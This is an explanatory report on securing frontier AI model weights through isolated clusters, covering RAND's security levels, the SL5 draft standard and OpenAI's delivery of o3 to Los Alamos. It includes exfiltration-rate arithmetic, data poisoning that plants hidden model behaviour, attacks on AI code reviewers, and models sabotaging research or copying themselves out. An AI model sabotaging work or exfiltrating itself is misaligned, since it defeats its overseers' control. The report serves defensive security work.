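The seven reports contained 48 recommendations, of which 22 were still open in September 2025. Of those 22, 14 concerned policies and procedures, and only two concerned giving people the right equipment. In December 2025 the inspectors asked the department's chief information officer to provide approved, easy-to-use tools that work on mobile devices and handle both classified and unclassified information. The official doing that job partly agreed, and conceded that the existing tools didn't fully meet commands' need to exchange unclassified messages securely with coalition partners.

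The rules also conflicted on who could approve an exception. The messaging instruction requires an emergency or other critical mission need, no practical official alternative, and a benefit to a government mission. It lets the head of each part of the department approve exceptions, but a 2023 memo gave the final decision to the department's chief information security officer, so a commander who wanted to follow the rules could reasonably have asked the wrong person. The department revised the instruction on 12 March 2025, three days before the strikes, without resolving the conflict. The chief information officer's office agreed to fix it.

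The inspectors recommended special training for senior leaders, with a test at the end. They wrote in the Hegseth report that "implementation of and adherence to" this recommendation would eliminate noncompliance. This is close to a tautology, since people who adhere to the rules are complying with them. Training can help someone who doesn't know that Signal is forbidden, or who thinks its encryption makes it acceptable. It is less likely to help with people like Marrero, who knew a great deal about information security and hid what she was doing.

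The most useful recommendation was to find out how widely staff use unapproved apps for official business, which apps they use, what they share and what the risks are. The Pentagon's intelligence and security office replied that it could not measure this, partly because of privacy and limits on its authority. It offered to add two questions to a survey tentatively planned for 2027, on whether leaders knew if their staff used such apps and whether the leaders had done anything about it.

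The inspectors rejected this as too slow and too limited, and DoD OIG still listed the recommendation as open in April 2026. The proposed questions would measure what supervisors know, which can be very little, as the network aboard USS Manchester shows. An anonymous survey of staff would avoid much of the privacy problem. It could also cover which approved tool they tried first and how long they waited for it.

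## Isolated computing clusters for frontier AI models, 2024 to 2026

An AI company's most valuable files are its model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying for the training or accepting the developer's limits on its use. RAND estimated the running cost at less than half a US cent for about 750 words.

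Model weights are therefore an obvious candidate for the kind of isolation SIPRNet has, but existing systems and proposals isolate them to different degrees. Some companies only limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. A draft industry standard would air-gap the whole research network. Los Alamos already runs a commercial model on a classified network.

### RAND's five security levels

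RAND interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should stop. SL3 should stop criminal groups and dishonest employees, and SL4 should stop most routine operations by the leading state hackers. SL5 should stop the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities.

At SL3, even authorised researchers can't read the weights freely. One option RAND offers is a server that runs any code they like but returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour. Another is an isolated computer in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. RAND would let 100 people use the server and 50 use the isolated computer, but would allow only 20 to copy the weights.

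SL4 enforces the limit in hardware, for example with low-bandwidth cables. RAND suggests that all network connections combined should let out no more than about 5% of the weights' size per year. Staff would also remove USB ports or fill them with epoxy, and turn off autorun, the Windows feature that agent.btz used to spread.

At SL5, the weights are on a completely isolated network, and several people must review and approve anything that leaves it, including paper. No more than 50 gigabytes may leave in a month by all routes combined. Any device used to carry data out must have a capacity of less than 1 percent of the size of the full weights. RAND thinks optical discs might be suitable because they hold little data and are easy to destroy.

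RAND also described an alternative, a tamperproof device that would run the model but have no way to output its weights. RAND knew of no such device. In 2024 it concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Companies were far from that level when the task force started. One of the task force's leaders, Thiergart (2025), said in the conference talk *Security* that model weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops.

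*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the task force's first draft, describes one isolated network inside another. The outer network has no connection to the internet or any other external network, but like SIPRNet it can cover several sites, including offices, joined by encrypted links. Each link needs two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

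This network contains "Weight Enclaves", which hold the machines that work directly with the weights. Each enclave must be in a single building, and hardware limits how much data can leave it. Only tested and cryptographically signed code can run there, and nobody may write or try out code interactively. Most experiments run in the outer network, where the rules are looser. These include experiments that AI models write and run themselves, which the draft treats as a main reason for building such a network.

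An enclave's data transfer limit is too low for moving a whole model to another site, so Thiergart and colleagues require larger transfers to go on encrypted physical media. This makes removable media the official route for the company's most valuable file. They acknowledge in the draft that this may make it impractical to train one model across several sites, since updates between the machines would have to go by courier.

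The draft's acknowledgements list security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, with a note that inclusion doesn't mean endorsement. The draft leaves the size of the outbound limit for later work, so it is hard to say how much the design would hinder researchers.

Other groups have arrived at isolation for different reasons. A proposal published by IFP, a US think tank, calls for a national sprint to reach SL5. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) argues that AI data centres face both hostile states and sophisticated insiders because they concentrate so much value. Draft guidance from NIST recommends physical air gaps "sometimes", according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*. The purpose in that passage is to protect training data from tampering rather than to prevent the theft of weights.

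A cluster that only runs a finished model is much easier to isolate. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 buildings with data diodes for such clusters and concludes that they can be built now with proven technology. This is consistent with RAND's pessimism in 2024 because the new proposal covers a narrower job. The buildings run fixed software, have limited connections, and admit few people. RAND accepts that these limits rule out many uses and recommends the buildings for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

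### Limits already in use

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced what it called preliminary limits on data leaving the environments that hold its model weights. *Activating ASL3 Protections* lists them among more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people authorise access to the weights. The controls were aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state, so they correspond more closely to RAND's third level than to its fifth. In its accompanying report, Anthropic wrote that its first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect". OpenAI also controls outgoing data, according to the news report *OpenAI Warns Its New Models Pose High Security Risk*.

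These limits slow theft but don't create an air gap. In 2026 both companies also cut some of their work off from the internet. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its frontier training now runs with no live internet access. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

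Neither step necessarily isolates the weights in RAND's sense, because a training job may have no route to the internet while its cluster still connects to the company's other systems. In August, OpenAI was separating riskier workloads from the internet and removing potentially vulnerable shared services so that one compromised job wouldn't give an intruder access to the rest of the network, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

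### The delivery to Los Alamos

In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory announced an agreement to use OpenAI's models on Venado, one of its supercomputers. The laboratory planned to move Venado to a classified network and share it with the other two nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*, OpenAI promised a selective review of how the laboratories would use its models, with advice from OpenAI researchers with security clearances.

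The weights of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, reached Los Alamos that May in locked metal briefcases under armed guard, according to Keating (2026) in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, a Vox article written after a visit to the laboratory. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reproduces parts of the article, including a statement that Venado moved to a secure network in August. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August that Venado was running o3, but dated the move only to earlier that year.

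OpenAI's model weights reached Los Alamos through an approved transfer on removable media, which mostly moved data to a more highly classified network. The main risk to the laboratory was therefore that the delivery contained something harmful, but no reviewer can read a file of weights the way an expert reads a report. The laboratory could check that the file was the one OpenAI had sent, but had to trust OpenAI about its contents. OpenAI had to trust the laboratory not to let the weights out.

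Once Venado is on the classified network, researchers can use the model on secret work without sending their questions to a company's servers, but every new version of the model needs another approved delivery. This is manageable for a finished model that changes a few times a year, but it would be unworkable for the code of a team that is still developing one.

### What has to cross

A team training a model inside an isolated cluster has to bring in its own code, third-party software and a great deal of data. It has to take out results and logs of each run, and sometimes checkpoints, which are saved copies of a partly trained model. Each of these transfers has a counterpart in the defence record.

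| What crosses | Direction | Closest defence problem | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' code | In | The queue for a single transfer agent | It changes many times a day |
| Software packages and updates | In | South Korea's antivirus update server | Many machines accept files from one source |
| Training data | In | The road map scanned on its way up to SIPRNet | A malware scan doesn't judge the content |
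| Results | Out | The two-page report that an expert must read | A short text can reveal a valuable method |
| Logs | Out | Compiled programs that reviewers can't read | They are bulky enough to hide other data |
| Checkpoints | Out | Maps too big to email, which analysts burned to discs | A checkpoint contains the weights |

Packages may be the most difficult incoming items to handle. A researcher who installs one popular tool usually gets dozens of others that it depends on, each from a different author. RAND thought that popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict security review for this reason. Companies would have to either work very hard to secure them or write their own.

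Training data is a harder problem than the road map because ordinary text can do damage. Someone can publish web pages that teach a model a hidden harmful behavior but contain no malicious code for a scanner to find. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all incoming data in a physically separate staging area until software has screened it. People would then review whatever the software flagged, or a sample if there was too much. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current detection methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. Staging would still keep unscreened data out and leave a record of what came in.

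The best way to handle logs is to send fewer of them out of the enclave. A program inside can average a run's measurements and release a page of figures instead of several gigabytes of raw output. A human reviewer can check that page, though someone determined could still hide a little data in the last decimal places. The draft standard recommends summarizing logs this way and deleting the working notes that a model produces before its answer.

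Most checkpoints don't need to leave the enclave. Teams save them to resume training after a fault, and a disk inside the enclave is good enough for that. Teams may want to export one when another site needs the model, or when a researcher's favourite analysis tool is only available elsewhere. RAND noted that popular software for debugging models and studying how they work requires full access to the weights, so it doesn't meet even the SL3 rules. Moving those tools into the enclave removes a good reason to copy the weights out.

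### Illustration: a trillion parameters

If a model has a trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) and each takes up one byte, the file is 1,000 gigabytes, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it over a one-gigabit network link, which carries a billion bits a second, takes about 2.2 hours. Under a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, it takes 100 days.

A thief might not need the whole file. RAND warned that a copy with only four bits (half a byte) per parameter could still work well, and that in some designs a quarter of the weights might be enough to give dangerous abilities. The table shows how this changes the figures.

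| What the thief copies | Size | DVDs | One-gigabit link | 10 GB a day | 50 GB a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bytes per parameter | 2 TB | 426 | 4.4 hours | 200 days | 40 months |
| One byte | 1 TB | 213 | 2.2 hours | 100 days | 20 months |
| Half a byte | 500 GB | 107 | 1.1 hours | 50 days | 10 months |
| A quarter of the half-byte copy | 125 GB | 27 | 17 minutes | 12.5 days | 2.5 months |

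The model and the daily cap are invented, and the DVDs hold 4.7 gigabytes each. The last column uses RAND's monthly allowance for SL5.

A cap of 10 gigabytes a day, which seems to give the company more than three months to notice a theft, may therefore give it less than two weeks. RAND advises assuming that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of their actual size, and setting the limit accordingly. For SL4, it suggests a limit of 5% a year. That would allow 50 gigabytes a year for the one-terabyte file, so a full copy would take 20 years.

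At SL5, RAND allows 50 gigabytes a month to leave by all routes combined, and several people must approve each item. That is 12 times the SL4 figure for this model, but SL5 is not looser, because the SL4 limit on network connections that run without anyone checking each transfer still applies.

None of these caps limits what someone can carry out on a pocket drive. One drive can hold the full terabyte, and at a gigabyte a second it fills in about 17 minutes. Carrying it past the guard once moves as much data as the network would release in 100 days. Even one unreviewed drive a month averages about 33 gigabytes a day, more than three times the cap.

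The limit on the network is useful only if exceptions for removable media are equally tight. After the WikiLeaks disclosures, 12% of SIPRNet machines could still write to removable media. At the same rate, a cluster with 500 workstations would have 60 that could fill a drive, and a thief would need only one. RAND's capacity rule addresses this well. For a one-terabyte model, it allows only devices that hold less than 10 gigabytes, which permits DVDs but excludes pocket drives. A thief would have to carry out more than 200 discs to steal the full model, or more than 100 for the half-byte copy.

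The encrypted drives that carry weights between enclaves need an exemption from that rule, which makes them a serious security risk. Encryption protects them only if the courier, unlike the users of the military's encrypted memory sticks, can't unlock them. Under the SL5 draft, the chips that run the model would hold the keys, and the weights would be decrypted only inside those chips. If this works as designed, a stolen drive is useless without the chips at its destination. The company would still have to track how many drives it has and where they are, which both Los Alamos and the FBI found difficult.

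### How far the defence comparison holds

Speed is the clearest difference. An Air Force photographer could burn the day's pictures to a CD once and be finished, whereas a researcher may change a program, run it, find a mistake and change it again several times in a morning. For SL4, RAND wants a delay of at least 24 hours on changes to the code that controls access to the weights, so that several people can see and block them. The rule applies only to that code, but a team that needed ten successive fixes to it would wait at least ten days.

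AI systems that write code may make this worse because they can produce changes much faster than people can review them, and a company will be tempted to let other AI systems do the reviewing. Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may write inputs to fool AI reviewers. They also count AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out as insider threats, though the first draft has no measures aimed only at such models.

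Companies also can't court-martial employees, though they can dismiss or sue them. RAND suggests warning staff that the company will prosecute anyone who tampers with sensitive files. Companies can't investigate applicants as a government can before it grants a clearance, and the draft standard leaves open whether private vetting can ever be good enough. It also leaves open whether companies could legally monitor staff closely enough in states such as California and Illinois.

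Rules and penalties may matter less than how quickly people can transfer data through approved means. Airmen continued to plug in forbidden devices even though they risked losing their accounts, and Hegseth used Signal although the department's rules forbade it. A company whose approved transfers take ten minutes could well see fewer violations than a military unit whose transfers take a day.

In other respects, AI companies have an easier task. A company would have to isolate only a few data centres and offices, whereas SIPRNet had about 2,000 locations. The company also buys its own machines and can choose one configuration for all of them, while the Pentagon had to secure a mixture of existing equipment.

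Before it closes the network, a company can also build transfer tools such as an internal library of checked packages, an automatic system for testing and signing code, and filters that shrink the logs. When the Pentagon banned flash drives in 2008, its staff had to improvise. But a company that is able to build these tools may still not do so. The CIA's developers were highly skilled, yet the network that held their hacking tools had no effective control over removable media.

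Model weights also differ from classified reports in how much a thief must take. A stolen document can do harm at two pages, so a limit on data volume protects classified reports rather badly. Under a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, the contents of a full CD, about 700 megabytes, could leave the network in less than two hours. Weights are useful only in bulk, so a volume limit gives AI companies a defence that the Army didn't have against Manning.

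That advantage doesn't extend to the knowledge of how to build a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that some of it can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. An AI company can therefore keep a model's weights inside an isolated cluster and still lose the methods that produced them, a problem much like the Pentagon's.

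The comparison also becomes weaker if models get smaller. A rate limit depends on the weights being much larger than anything that legitimately leaves the cluster, and both RAND and the draft standard say that companies would need other controls if that changed.

### Strict isolation and the pace of research

The first argument for strict isolation is that standard industry methods can't protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, as RAND judged in 2024. Such states collect software flaws that the manufacturers don't know about, so even a fully updated system is vulnerable. RAND cites earlier research in which the median time before anyone else discovered such a flaw was five years. Isolation also helps after an attacker gets in. For example, agent.btz could hardly contact its makers from the classified networks. A company can usually make up a delay caused by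 isolation, but it can't get stolen weights back.

However, isolation makes work harder every day, while the theft it prevents may never happen. In August 2026, OpenAI paused a significant number of its training and evaluation workloads until it had moved them to more secure environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. This disruption came mainly from converting an existing system in a hurry, and a cluster designed for isolation would avoid much of it. The pause is little indication of how fast people work after the move.

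RAND's experts disagreed about limits on output. Some considered them an extremely useful protection that would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and severely harmful to that work. The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, and others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impossible. The disagreement isn't surprising, since hardly anyone had tried these arrangements.

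The objection is more serious if slow transfers also make the cluster less secure. Under RAND's rules for SL5, nobody may connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to repair a critical fault while the service is down. The rule is sensible, but it is also the one engineers would find hardest to obey when under pressure to restore service. The connection that apparently let hackers into South Korea's military network was left over from maintenance. A company that adopts the rule therefore needs diagnostic tools and spare parts inside the cluster before anything breaks.

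Strict controls also hinder some work more than other work. Training and experiments need constant transfers, while a finished model on fixed software, such as o3 at Los Alamos, needs few. The draft standard keeps most researchers outside the enclaves to reduce this burden. Whether that is enough depends on how often they need something from inside and how long they wait for it. The SL5 team is now building prototypes of mock data centres in coordination with AI companies, according to MATS's *Guy*, a profile of one of its researchers. A mock data centre contains no real weights, so the team could let researchers try to work in it, time each request, and record every shortcut they took.
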